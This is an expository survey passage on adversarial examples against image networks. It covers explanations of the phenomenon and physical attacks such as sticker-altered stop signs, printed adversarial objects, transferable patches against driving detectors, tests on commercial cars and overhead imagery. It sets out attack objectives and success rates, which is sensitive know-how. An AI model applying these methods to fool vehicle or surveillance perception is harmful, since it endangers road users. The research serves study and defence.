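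A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. Gilmer and colleagues then searched for errors by running projected gradient descent along the surface of the sphere, so that every point it reached was a valid input with the same right answer. The search found errors, and the average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error was 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. In tests with fewer than 100 dimensions, the same search found no errors.

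They proved that this has to happen to any classifier that makes a small share of errors. If a classifier gets a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance $d$ from a random point to the nearest error can be at most about

$$d \approx \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1 percent gives a distance of about 0.10, and an error rate of one in a million gives about 0.21. Making the classifier ten thousand times more accurate only doubles the distance.

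The reason is that almost all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies near its equator, whichever point you pick as the pole. Errors are farthest from the other points when they are gathered in a cap around one pole, but even a cap covering 1 percent of the surface reaches almost to the equator, where nearly all the points are. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on the task, and the networks' errors were about as far away as the formula allows. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* that if a class takes up enough of the space, nearly every point in it is close to the class boundary, whatever the boundary's shape.

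Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so it doesn't specifically target these errors. Gilmer and colleagues initialised a simple network with weights that classified both spheres perfectly, then trained it. The average loss fell, but the worst-case loss rose, and after 1,000 steps they could find adversarial examples again.

Photographs, however, are not spread evenly over a sphere, and Gilmer and colleagues showed that this matters even for handwritten digits. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1 percent of the digits and lay at an average L2 distance of 6.59 from them. A real convolutional network had a slightly lower error rate, 0.7 percent, but its errors lay at an average distance of only 1.3. The geometry of the digits would therefore allow errors to be about five times as far away at a similar error rate, so something else must bring the network's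 errors so close. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also concludes that the sphere result probably doesn't explain real adversarial examples by itself.

*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a robust classifier even for the spheres. It links any two points closer than a certain threshold. Random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, and points on the outer sphere are farther apart, so the inner points form one cluster and the outer points stay isolated. A small perturbation doesn't change the links. This is compatible with the proof by Gilmer and colleagues, because the share of points the classifier gets wrong shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.

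### Patterns that are useful but fragile

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks respond to the perturbations because the perturbations contain real evidence of an object's class. On this view, photographs of dogs and frogs differ both in the shapes people see and in faint patterns people don't use. Those patterns help a network classify ordinary photographs, and an attacker can change them by altering the image only slightly.

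Their definitions assume two classes, with the label $y$ equal to +1 or −1. A feature $f$ is any calculation that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. It is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all images and their labels. The feature is robust if it remains useful after an attacker has made the worst change allowed to each image:

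$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

$\Delta(x)$ is the set of perturbations within the budget, and "inf" means the lowest value that any of them can produce. A fragile feature, which Ilyas and colleagues call "non-robust", meets the first condition but not the second. Suppose a feature averages 0.5 in the first formula, and an attacker can shift its value by 0.8 on any image. Its average under attack is −0.3, so it points to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards a network for using both kinds of feature, because the loss does not distinguish an ear from a faint texture.

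Ilyas and colleagues first tried to remove the fragile features from a training set. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. To make a substitute for each photograph, they altered an unrelated photograph until an adversarially trained network responded to it as it did to the original. A new network, trained on the substitutes in the ordinary way, correctly classified 85.4 percent of ordinary test images, and 48.2 percent under attack with an L2 budget of 0.25. Under the same attack, a network trained on the original photographs classified 4.5 percent correctly, and one trained on substitutes made with an ordinary network classified 0.8 percent correctly. Changing only the training data therefore had a large effect on robustness, although the adversarially trained network still did much better, classifying 82.5 percent correctly under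 the attack.

### Training on images with the wrong labels

In the key experiment, Ilyas and colleagues did the reverse and tried to leave only the fragile features as a guide to the labels. They took each training photograph, chose a target class, and computed a small perturbation that made an ordinary network give that answer. They limited the perturbation's L2 norm to 0.5, or about 2.3 brightness steps per value if spread evenly. They then stored the altered photograph under the target label, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "frog". To a person, almost the whole training set looked mislabelled.

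They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels. In one version they chose the target classes at random. In the other they moved every class to the next one on the list, so the target class for every dog, for example, was frog. They also repeated both versions with perturbations computed on an adversarially trained network, which relies much less on fragile features.

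| Training labels | Network used to compute the perturbations | Accuracy on ordinary test images |
|---|---|---|
| True labels, unaltered images | None | 95.3% |
| Random target classes | Ordinary | 63.3% |
| Next class on the list | Ordinary | 43.7% |
| Random target classes | Adversarially trained | 25.2% |
| Next class on the list | Adversarially trained | 5.8% |

Random guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. The new network had seen frog labels mostly on pictures that did not look like frogs, yet it recognised many real frogs. It could have learned this only from the perturbations, which must therefore contain patterns that also occur in real photographs of the target class.

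The version with shifted labels is the more demanding test. A network that learned from the visible shapes would call real dogs frogs and score close to zero. When the perturbations came from the adversarially trained network, the new network did mostly follow the shapes, giving the true label 5.8 percent of the time and the shifted label 65.5 percent. With perturbations from the ordinary network, it gave the true label 43.7 percent of the time and the shifted label only 16.2 percent, although the shapes were also available to learn from. The networks also scored 55 and 44 percent on a separately collected set of test photographs, so the result doesn't depend on one test set.

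Ilyas and colleagues got higher scores, 87.9 and 64.4 percent, with larger photographs of animals in nine groups. These scores are harder to interpret because the groups are unequal, with dogs making up 118 of the 203 original classes.

The result counts against explanations based on overfitting, because a perturbation that exploited only chance patterns in the training set would not teach a new network to recognise new photographs. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) proposed that the boundary between classes extends beyond the region where real images lie and can tilt so that it passes very close to them. They suspected overfitting and hoped that better regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting such chance patterns, would help.

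Fragile features may also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If these features are in the photographs themselves, separately trained networks will tend to learn the same ones, and a perturbation that reverses them will mislead all of those networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the photographs with shifted labels. Adversarial examples from the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these photographs. Five designs is a small sample, but the same pattern appeared when the researchers counted only attacks that produced the intended wrong class.

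More recent evidence suggests that ordinary networks only partly share these features. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, studied image networks that researchers use to predict brain activity. Small perturbations computed on adversarially trained networks also worked on other designs, but those computed on ordinary networks often did not. This fits an explanation in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), which described fragile features as small patterns entangled with the larger ones that people recognise, and predicted that attacks computed on robust networks should transfer better.

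### Objections to the relabelling experiment

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published comments on the experiment, and *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) collected the replies. In one comment, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer to other networks. A new network trained on them, with labels changed to match the first network's errors, learned nothing useful about ordinary photographs. Some adversarial examples therefore exploit a flaw in one network rather than a real pattern in the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, but argue that useful fragile features are enough to keep networks vulnerable as long as training doesn't discourage their use. They also say the finding supports their account, under which a network should learn nothing useful from perturbations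 that don't transfer.

The perturbations might also contain faint traces of robust features, such as a hint of a frog's outline. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured these traces and found that they could account for a small part of the accuracy when the labels were random. They are a poor explanation for the accuracy when the labels were shifted, because the robust features then mostly point to the wrong class.

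*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) raises the other objection, which is to the definition of a useful but fragile feature. The sum of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one meets that definition, even though an attacker who reverses the sum changes only its useless part. Ilyas and colleagues admit that their definition allows this, but reply that a network trained on such perturbations would not have learned to classify real photographs.

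*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* interprets the experiment differently, as a form of distillation, in which a new network learns to copy an old one from the old one's answers, whether or not they are correct. Ilyas and colleagues respond that the experiment works even when the two networks have different designs, so the new network can't be copying weights and must be learning features, as they had claimed. They add that the labels on Nakkiran's pictures also matched the old network's answers, but the new network learned nothing from them.

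A later training method gives the theory some indirect support. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) left the most important regions of each picture unperturbed during adversarial training. Accuracy on ordinary pictures rose, as one would expect if those regions contain fragile but useful features.

### Features packed into shared directions

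The newest explanation concerns how a network stores features. Each internal layer turns the image into a list of numbers, and the network represents a feature as a direction in the space of those lists. ResNet-18, a common image network, has 512 numbers in its last internal layer but has to choose among 1,000 classes. At most 512 directions can be at right angles to each other, so some of the class directions must overlap. Researchers call this superposition.

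Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, describe the cost. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, the layer's activity is $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$. When the network reads off feature $j$, it gets

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

for directions of length one. The sum on the right is interference from other features. An ordinary picture activates few features, so the interference is small. An attacker can slightly activate many features at once, chosen so that their interference adds up. This resembles the linear account, with overlapping features in place of pixels.

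Stevinson and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial task in which each input number is evidence for one class and the right answer is the class with the largest total. They passed the inputs through a narrow layer, which forced the class directions to overlap, and derived the best perturbation from those directions. Projected gradient descent found almost the same perturbations, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (identical directions score 1, and random directions scored 0). When they made the layer wide enough to give every class its own direction, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

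They could also control how often attacks transferred between networks by changing the correlations between inputs. When the inputs were statistically independent, each network arranged its directions differently, and 5 percent of attacks transferred. When correlations between inputs left only one good arrangement, 98 percent transferred.

The evidence is weaker in vision transformers trained on photographs. An attack that made a network label a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". Stevinson and colleagues tested whether the overlap between class directions predicted such side effects. On CIFAR-10, with the last internal layer narrowed to two numbers, the correlation was 0.89, but the network was only 58.7 percent accurate on ordinary images. With ten numbers, one per class, the correlation was 0.16. In networks without a narrow layer, the correlation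 rose again when stronger regularisation confined their activity to fewer dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability, but they do not conclude that it is necessary.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In small artificial networks that represented 100 features with only 20 numbers, vulnerability generally rose with superposition, and adversarial training reduced both. They could not control superposition in a real image network, so they compared versions of ResNet-18 with different amounts of adversarial training. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a few features at a time, was more accurate on the more robust versions, which they take as a sign of less superposition.

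They also counted active features in the last group of layers. Projected gradient descent raised the average from 126 to 351, as the theory predicts, but the fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, notes that much of the evidence from trained networks depends on such indirect measures, and cautions that a formula for the attack does not show that the attack works because of superposition.

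### Observations that separate the explanations

All four accounts predict that a computed perturbation will succeed where random noise of the same size fails, and that networks of many designs will be vulnerable. Another successful attack therefore doesn't support one account over the others.

The agreement between networks on the same wrong class is more informative. The sphere proof limits the distance to the nearest error wherever the errors lie, so it doesn't explain why two networks would mistake the same 4 for the same other digit. Similar linear weights, similar fragile features and similar arrangements of directions would each explain this. Geometry doesn't predict the result of the relabelling experiment either, but that result doesn't rule out the linear account, since the weights of a linear classifier also reflect useful patterns. Gorton and Lewis argue that the result is also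 consistent with superposition, because the perturbations would contain overlapping combinations of useful features, but they did not test this.

Two experiments point to different causes. Ilyas and colleagues kept ordinary training but switched the data to the substitute photographs, and robustness rose. Stevinson and colleagues kept the artificial task the same but widened one layer of the network, and the adversarial examples disappeared. That network was entirely linear, so linearity alone was not enough to make it vulnerable. But the correct answer in the task was itself a simple sum of the inputs, whereas the correct label for a photograph is not. Both the data and the way a network stores features can matter, and Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they cannot say how much of a real network's vulnerability comes from superposition.

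## Altered objects: signs, patches and vehicle coverings

Most of the perturbations measured so far reached the network as exact pixel values. An attacker who alters a real stop sign cannot control those values exactly, because the printer, the weather and the camera all change the pattern before it reaches the network.

### What a pattern on a real object must survive

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) lists obstacles that a pattern on a road sign must overcome. Distance, angle and light change, dirt can settle on the sign or the lens, and the attacker cannot alter the background, which changes with the viewpoint.

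Distance alone removes detail. Suppose a camera records 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view, and a stop sign is 76 centimetres wide. The sign is about 126 pixels wide from 10 metres away, but only about 32 from 40 metres. At that distance, each pixel blends everything within a square about 2.4 centimetres wide, so any finer pattern averages out. The camera then adds noise, adjusts brightness and colour, and usually compresses the image, which tends to remove faint detail first.

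Printers cause trouble too, because they can't reproduce every colour a computer can specify. Eykholt and colleagues handle this with a penalty borrowed from earlier work on face recognition, the non-printability score:

$$\text{NPS} = \sum_{c \in R} \prod_{c' \in P} |c - c'|$$

Here $R$ is the set of colours in the pattern and $P$ is a set of colours the printer can produce. If a colour in the pattern matches any printable colour, one factor in its product is zero, so it adds nothing to the penalty.

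Some perturbations survive printing without any such precautions. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) describes a 2016 experiment in which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed adversarial images, photographed them with a phone and found that a classifier still misread them. Unlike a car's camera, though, the phone faced the page almost squarely and had the help of software that used printed markers to straighten and crop each photograph.

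### The objection from changing viewpoints

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that a moving camera removes most of the threat. They added adversarial patterns to photographs of stop signs, allowing very large changes to the images. They computed some patterns using YOLO, a fast object detector, and others using a traffic sign classifier. They then printed the altered photographs on A4 paper, photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres to imitate a full-size sign a few metres from a car, and counted how often YOLO found the signs.

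| Printed sign | Detected from 0.5 m | Detected from 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, first set | 65% | 28% |
| Repeated small steps, computed on the detector | 29% | 27% |
| Unaltered, second set | 67% | 30% |
| One large step, computed on the classifier | 47% | 7% |

The pattern computed on the detector cut the detection rate by more than half from close up, but had almost no effect from farther away. The pattern computed on the classifier was coarser and worked better from farther away. Lu and colleagues concluded that a pattern works best at one particular distance. A car photographs a sign many times as it approaches, so it would read the sign correctly in most frames, and a majority vote would give the right answer.

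They also attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely misread the altered signs. It once labelled a sign a sports ball for two frames, which they attributed to ordinary error.

These experiments were a fair test of the attacks of the time, but not of what attacks could achieve. The detector missed most of the unaltered signs at 1.5 metres, so there were few detections for an attack to prevent at that distance. Lu and colleagues also acknowledge that their attack on the detector was inefficient because it also targeted outputs unrelated to stop signs. Most importantly, they had computed each pattern for a single view. They left open whether anyone could construct a pattern that worked from most distances and angles, and said that if nobody could, adversarial examples might be just a curiosity.

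### Optimising over many simulated views

Athalye and colleagues constructed such patterns with a method they called expectation over transformation. Instead of making a pattern that works in one picture and hoping it survives, the attacker simulates the changes in advance and searches for a pattern that works on average across them:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\ln p_{y'}(t(x'))\right] \quad \text{with} \quad \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[d(t(x'), t(x))\right] < \varepsilon$$

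Here $t$ is one simulated change, such as a rotation with dimmer light, drawn at random from a collection $T$. The wrong class the attacker wants is $y'$, and $p_{y'}$ is the network's confidence in it. The function $d$ measures how different the altered and original objects look after the same change, so the budget applies to what the camera would record.

Using the logarithm leads the search to patterns that work moderately well from every viewpoint. A pattern that produces 99 percent confidence in the wrong class from one viewpoint and 1 percent from nine others has an average logarithm of about −4.1. The average is about −0.5 for a pattern that produces 60 percent from all ten, so the search selects that one.

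At each step, the attacker draws a new batch of simulated views, computes the gradient for each view and averages the gradients. For a solid object, the attacker changes its surface colours, and a graphics program renders the object from different sides. Each pixel in the rendered picture is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so backpropagation can pass through the rendering as it does through a layer of the network.

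Athalye and colleagues first tested flat images. They altered 1,000 photographs, each towards a random wrong class, and then applied 1,000 random changes to each. Inception v3 assigned the chosen class 96.4 percent of the time on average. For 200 combinations of a simulated solid object and a target class, the average was 83.4 percent, but results varied widely between combinations. The solid objects also needed a larger perturbation, because an attacker generally has to change more to cover a wider range of views.

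The researchers then had two objects 3D-printed in colour. The printed colours were inaccurate and varied from one print to the next, so they added random colour errors to the simulation, along with camera noise and changes in light. They photographed each object 100 times from many angles.

| Printed object | Chosen wrong class | Given the chosen class | Given another wrong class | Given the right class |
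|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | Rifle | 82 | 16 | 2 |
| Baseball | Espresso | 59 | 31 | 10 |

The classifier had recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time. Many of the other wrong answers were close to the target. For the turtle, the most common answers after "rifle" were "revolver" and then "holster".

The turtle is better evidence that an adversarial object can fool a classifier from different angles than from different distances. The simulation allowed any rotation, but the farthest camera position was only 20 percent farther away than the nearest. Athalye and colleagues also had full access to the classifier's weights, and they offer no guarantee for conditions outside the simulated range.

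### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt and colleagues tested a much wider range of distances, from 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres). They suspected that simulation would miss some effects of real light and cameras, so they combined simulated changes with actual photographs of the sign under varied conditions. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations, minimises

$$\lambda\|M\delta\|_p + \text{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\left[L(x_i + T_i(M\delta), y')\right]$$

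The first term limits the size of the perturbation, and the second is the printing penalty. The third is the average loss for the wrong class over all the pictures $x_i$. The mask $M$ is 1 where the attacker may place a sticker and 0 elsewhere, and $T_i$ turns and scales the stickers to match the sign in each picture.

The mask made the attack practical. To design it, Eykholt and colleagues first allowed changes anywhere on the sign, using a version of the size penalty that concentrates them in a few places. This showed which areas influenced the classifier most. They then limited the mask to those areas and shaped it like graffiti, which people are used to seeing on signs.

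The researchers attacked two classifiers they had trained themselves. LISA-CNN, a small network for 17 kinds of US sign, was 91 percent accurate on its test images, and GTSRB-CNN, trained mostly on German signs, was 95.7 percent accurate. For the stationary tests, they photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle. For the drive-by tests, they filmed from a car at up to 20 miles per hour and classified every tenth frame.

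| Alteration to the stop sign | Classifier | Intended wrong answer | Success when stationary | Success when driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the sign | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti text | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 67% | Not reported |
| Black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | GTSRB-CNN | Speed limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

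These figures contradict the idea that any pattern works only within a narrow range of distances, although 15 pictures per alteration is a small sample. The graffiti text failed in five of its 15 pictures, all taken from 10 feet or closer, and succeeded in every picture from 15 feet or more. Some successes were by small margins. In one picture of the black and white stickers, taken from 5 feet, the network gave "speed limit 45" a confidence of 39 percent and "stop" 30 percent.

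The method also worked on objects other than signs. A single sticker made Inception v3 label a microwave oven as a phone in nine of ten pictures. The classifier labelled an altered coffee mug as a cash machine in 71.4 percent of pictures and never labelled it correctly.

### Why a misread sign could still be detected

In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues identified a weakness in the experiment in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. Both of Eykholt and colleagues' networks were classifiers, and a person had cropped every picture to the sign before the network received it, whereas a car has to find the sign first. When Lu and colleagues ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the published pictures and videos, both found the altered stop signs about as well as real ones.

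They suggested several reasons. Cropping tightly and resizing to a standard size removes most of the effect of distance and some of the effect of angle. A detector's boxes fit loosely and shift from frame to frame, so the pattern keeps moving relative to the box. The classifiers worked on images of only 32 by 32 pixels, in which a few stickers cover much of the evidence. Detectors can also use surroundings that cropping removes, such as a pole at a street corner.

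To test the effect of cropping, Eykholt and colleagues cropped the images partly at random, keeping most of the sign in each. The black and white stickers then produced the intended wrong answer 70 percent of the time on LISA-CNN and 60 percent on GTSRB-CNN. They produced a wrong answer of any kind 90 and 100 percent of the time, respectively. Loose cropping therefore weakened the attack but didn't stop it, so the difference between classifiers and detectors more likely explains why the detectors found the signs.

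In December 2017, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, three of the four researchers who had raised the objection, built examples that fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, including physical objects. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), they called the result surprising and noted that it required large perturbations. Eykholt and colleagues extended their own method to YOLO at about the same time. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes an attack that puts a dotted sticker on the camera instead of changing the objects in view.

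### How a visible patch outweighs the rest of the picture

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, stopped trying to keep the perturbation small. They replaced part of the picture with a brightly coloured patch that could have any content at all, and optimised it to work in any scene:

$$\max_{q} \; \mathbb{E}_{x, t, l}\left[\ln p_{y'}(A(q, x, l, t))\right]$$

The function $A$ applies a change $t$, such as a rotation or resizing, to the patch $q$ and pastes it into a picture $x$ at location $l$. The method is expectation over transformation, but it also averages over many pictures. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know where the patch will be used, and can share it as a file to print.

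In the best-known demonstration from "Adversarial Patch", the classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97 percent confidence. With a printed patch also on the table, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99 percent confidence, although the banana was still in full view.

Brown and colleagues think the patch exploits the way researchers set up classification. A photograph may contain several objects, but only one label counts as correct, so the network learns to pick out the most prominent one. The patch concentrates the features that the network associates with toasters far more than any real toaster does.

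A simplified calculation shows how a small patch can outweigh a larger object. ResNet-50, one of the five networks attacked in the study, reduces a picture to a grid of 7 by 7 positions and averages the score for each class over all 49. Suppose a banana covers 15 positions, each with a score of 20 for "banana". The average is 15 × 20 / 49, or about 6.1. An ordinary picture of a toaster covering five positions, also with a score of 20 at each, adds only about 2.0 to "toaster", so the network still answers "banana". But the network places no upper limit on the score at a position. If a patch raises the "toaster" score to 120 at those five positions, the average for "toaster" is about 12.2. The average for "banana" is still 6.1, so if these were the only two classes, the network would give "toaster" a probability of over 99 percent.

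The experiments are consistent with this account. Pasting in a picture of a real toaster worked far less well than pasting in the patch. Brown and colleagues also made the patch resemble a tie-dye pattern with a peace sign, and it kept much of its effect, so it doesn't need to look like a toaster to a person.

An attacker who knows the picture and the network can sometimes cause some error in a small picture by changing one pixel in a thousand. A patch must be much larger if it has to produce one chosen answer in any scene, on a network the attacker has never used. When Brown and colleagues tried the printed patch on another company's recognition app, it worked only if it filled a significant part of the image.

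A patch that makes a classifier report a toaster would probably not hide other objects from a detector, which would report them along with the toaster. To hide an object, an attacker usually places the patch on the object itself.

### Patches that work on unfamiliar detectors

An attacker rarely knows which detector a passing car uses. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) computed a patch, AdvAD, using two detectors at once. Their objective lowers the detectors' confidence that boxes contain objects, pushes the labels towards a target class, and penalises sharp contrasts between neighbouring pixels, which printing and photography would blur. While computing the patch, they varied the light and viewpoint, and blanked out random parts of it so that its effect would not depend on one small area. *Transferable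 Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) has the same aim for systems that detect people.

Zhu and colleagues pasted patches onto the centre of every object in a standard collection of photographs and measured mean average precision, a detection score from 0 to 100. Any patch hides part of the object, so the fair comparison is with a plain patch of the same size.

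| Patch on each object | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 60.1 | 52.5 | 56.2 |
| Plain white | 53.8 | 45.6 | 52.1 |
| Earlier method, computed on YOLOv5 | 25.2 | 33.6 | 37.5 |
| Computed on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN (AdvAD) | 23.6 | 29.3 | 32.1 |
| Computed on YOLOv5 and SSD | 33.1 | 33.9 | 21.0 |
| Computed on Faster R-CNN and SSD | 28.2 | 28.3 | 29.0 |

Each of the last three patches was tested on one detector that had not been used to design it. The patches lowered these detectors' scores by 12 to 26 points, or between a quarter and a half, compared with the white patch. This effect is substantial, but the detectors still found many of the objects.

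The advantage over earlier work is smaller. SSD, the only detector in the main comparison that AdvAD had not been computed on, scored about five points lower against AdvAD than against the earlier method. Removing the adaptive balance between the two detectors, which Zhu and colleagues present as one of their main contributions, changed no score by more than 0.4 points. Removing the penalty on sharp contrasts had a much larger effect, raising Faster R-CNN's score from 29.3 to 37.8. Oddly, YOLOv5 did better against a patch computed on itself and SSD than against one computed on the other two detectors.

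Zhu and colleagues placed patches on trucks in a driving simulator, then printed some and filmed them outdoors. They describe the success rates as high but show only example pictures, not the rates. In a demonstration at the DEF CON security conference in August 2026, a researcher drove a car covered in a computed pattern past a surveillance camera and called the pattern effective, according to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026). However, Paganini (2026), in *Project noRecognition*, noted significant differences between simulated and real-world results.

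### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign classifier, in which altered speed limit signs consistently misled a car's system in real driving. Because the result comes from one system, it doesn't show how common the weakness is.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from best-selling US brands. They chose three published methods that use stickers to hide signs from neural networks, including a version of Eykholt and colleagues' method designed for detectors. These were the only hiding methods that had already transferred between networks in physical tests. They rebuilt all three and checked them on the networks used in the original papers, where two performed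 about as well as reported and the third performed better.

The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the stickers using two publicly available detectors as substitutes. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limit signs, with one car recognising both. The researchers tested 30 combinations of car, sign, method and substitute detector. They drove past each sign three times and counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

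The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two. The overall success rate was 6.7 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers' transfer tests. Both successful combinations involved stop signs and the same car, which still read the altered speed limit signs correctly.

Laboratory results were also a poor guide to which method would work. Eykholt and colleagues' method produced one of the two successes, though it had transferred only 18.9 percent of the time in the original tests. The method with the highest reported transfer rate, 89.8 percent, failed on all four cars, although its inventors had shown it working on another commercial car.

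The test conditions limit what these failures prove. Wang and colleagues drove at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park, starting about 50 metres from the sign. At that speed the approach takes about 22 seconds, compared with a little over 3 seconds at 35 miles per hour, so the cars had far more time to recognise each sign than they would on most roads. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate counts all sales of five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four brands.

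### How a car's memory of signs affects an attack

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars stored the signs they detected. To test this, they parked each car, put a sign in view for one to three seconds, took it away and waited for up to a minute. When they then drove past the place where the sign had been, three of the four cars still responded as if it were there. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for at most three seconds, but these three cars kept it until they had passed the sign's position.

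This memory makes hiding a sign harder, because a single detection at any point in the approach is enough to defeat the attack. It makes faking a sign easier for the same reason. Wang and colleagues divide the approach into $m$ stretches, each just long enough for the car to detect and memorise a sign. If the attack succeeds in stretch $j$ with probability $f_j$, the chances of success for the whole approach are

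$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j, \qquad P_{\text{fake}} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-f_j)$$

With five stretches and a 50 percent chance of success in each, hiding succeeds about 3 percent of the time and faking about 97 percent. Under the majority vote that Lu and colleagues imagined in 2017, both would succeed half the time.

Wang and colleagues applied this reasoning to new measurements of the published attacks, assuming full access to the detectors and typical road speeds. Eykholt and colleagues' stickers hid a stop sign in 56.8 percent of frames on average. They worked almost every time from more than 20 metres away, but only 10 percent of the time between 5 and 10 metres. With memory included, the stickers' estimated success fell to 6.6 percent. Another method fell from 87.1 to 45.1 percent, but its inventors' fake stop sign had an estimated success of 87.6 percent. On detectors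 the attacker had not used, the estimates were 12.4 percent for hiding and 64.2 percent for faking.

The formula treats each stretch as independent, which probably exaggerates the effect. The same sticker stays on the sign, so a detector that misses the sign at 15 metres is more likely to miss it at 12 metres too. When failures cluster this way, hiding a sign is easier than the formula predicts, and faking one is harder.

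The tests on the cars also show that memory can't fully explain the failed attacks. The one car without a lasting memory detected every altered stop sign, while the car that missed some of them had one. The unknown differences between the cars' networks and the public detectors must also matter. Wang and colleagues describe memory only as a potential major factor. They did not test fake signs on the cars, so the prediction that faking is easier comes from calculation and tests on public detectors.

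When a sign is misread as a different sign, such as the stop sign read as "speed limit 45", the effect of memory depends on whether the car keeps its first reading or replaces it with later ones, which Wang and colleagues did not examine. If the car keeps its first reading, the attacker has to succeed from far away, where the sign looks small. If later readings replace it, a speed limit attack has to succeed in the last few metres.

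## Altered landscapes seen from aircraft and satellites

A satellite never gets a closer view of the ground, as a car does of a stop sign it approaches, and the people who look at satellite pictures have often never visited the places in them. Neural networks use these pictures to map land cover, find vehicles and assess damage after disasters, so an attacker might want to pass off a parking lot as a field or hide a row of trucks. Most of the evidence that this is possible comes from altered image files. The physical tests used cars with printed patterns on or around them, and none of the studies below changed the land itself.

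### How networks label the ground

Classifying whole overhead images is called scene classification. The UC Merced collection, a standard test of this task, has 2,100 aerial images in 21 classes, such as "forest", "river" and "parking lot". Land-cover mapping is semantic segmentation with classes such as road, grass and water.

Many overhead cameras record bands of light that people can't see. Near-infrared is especially useful, because healthy plants reflect it strongly and ordinary green paint usually doesn't. An attacker who edits an image file can change the near-infrared values as easily as the red ones, but an attacker on the ground needs a material with the right brightness in every band. Czaja, Fendley and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, point out that the available materials may therefore limit the possible perturbations.

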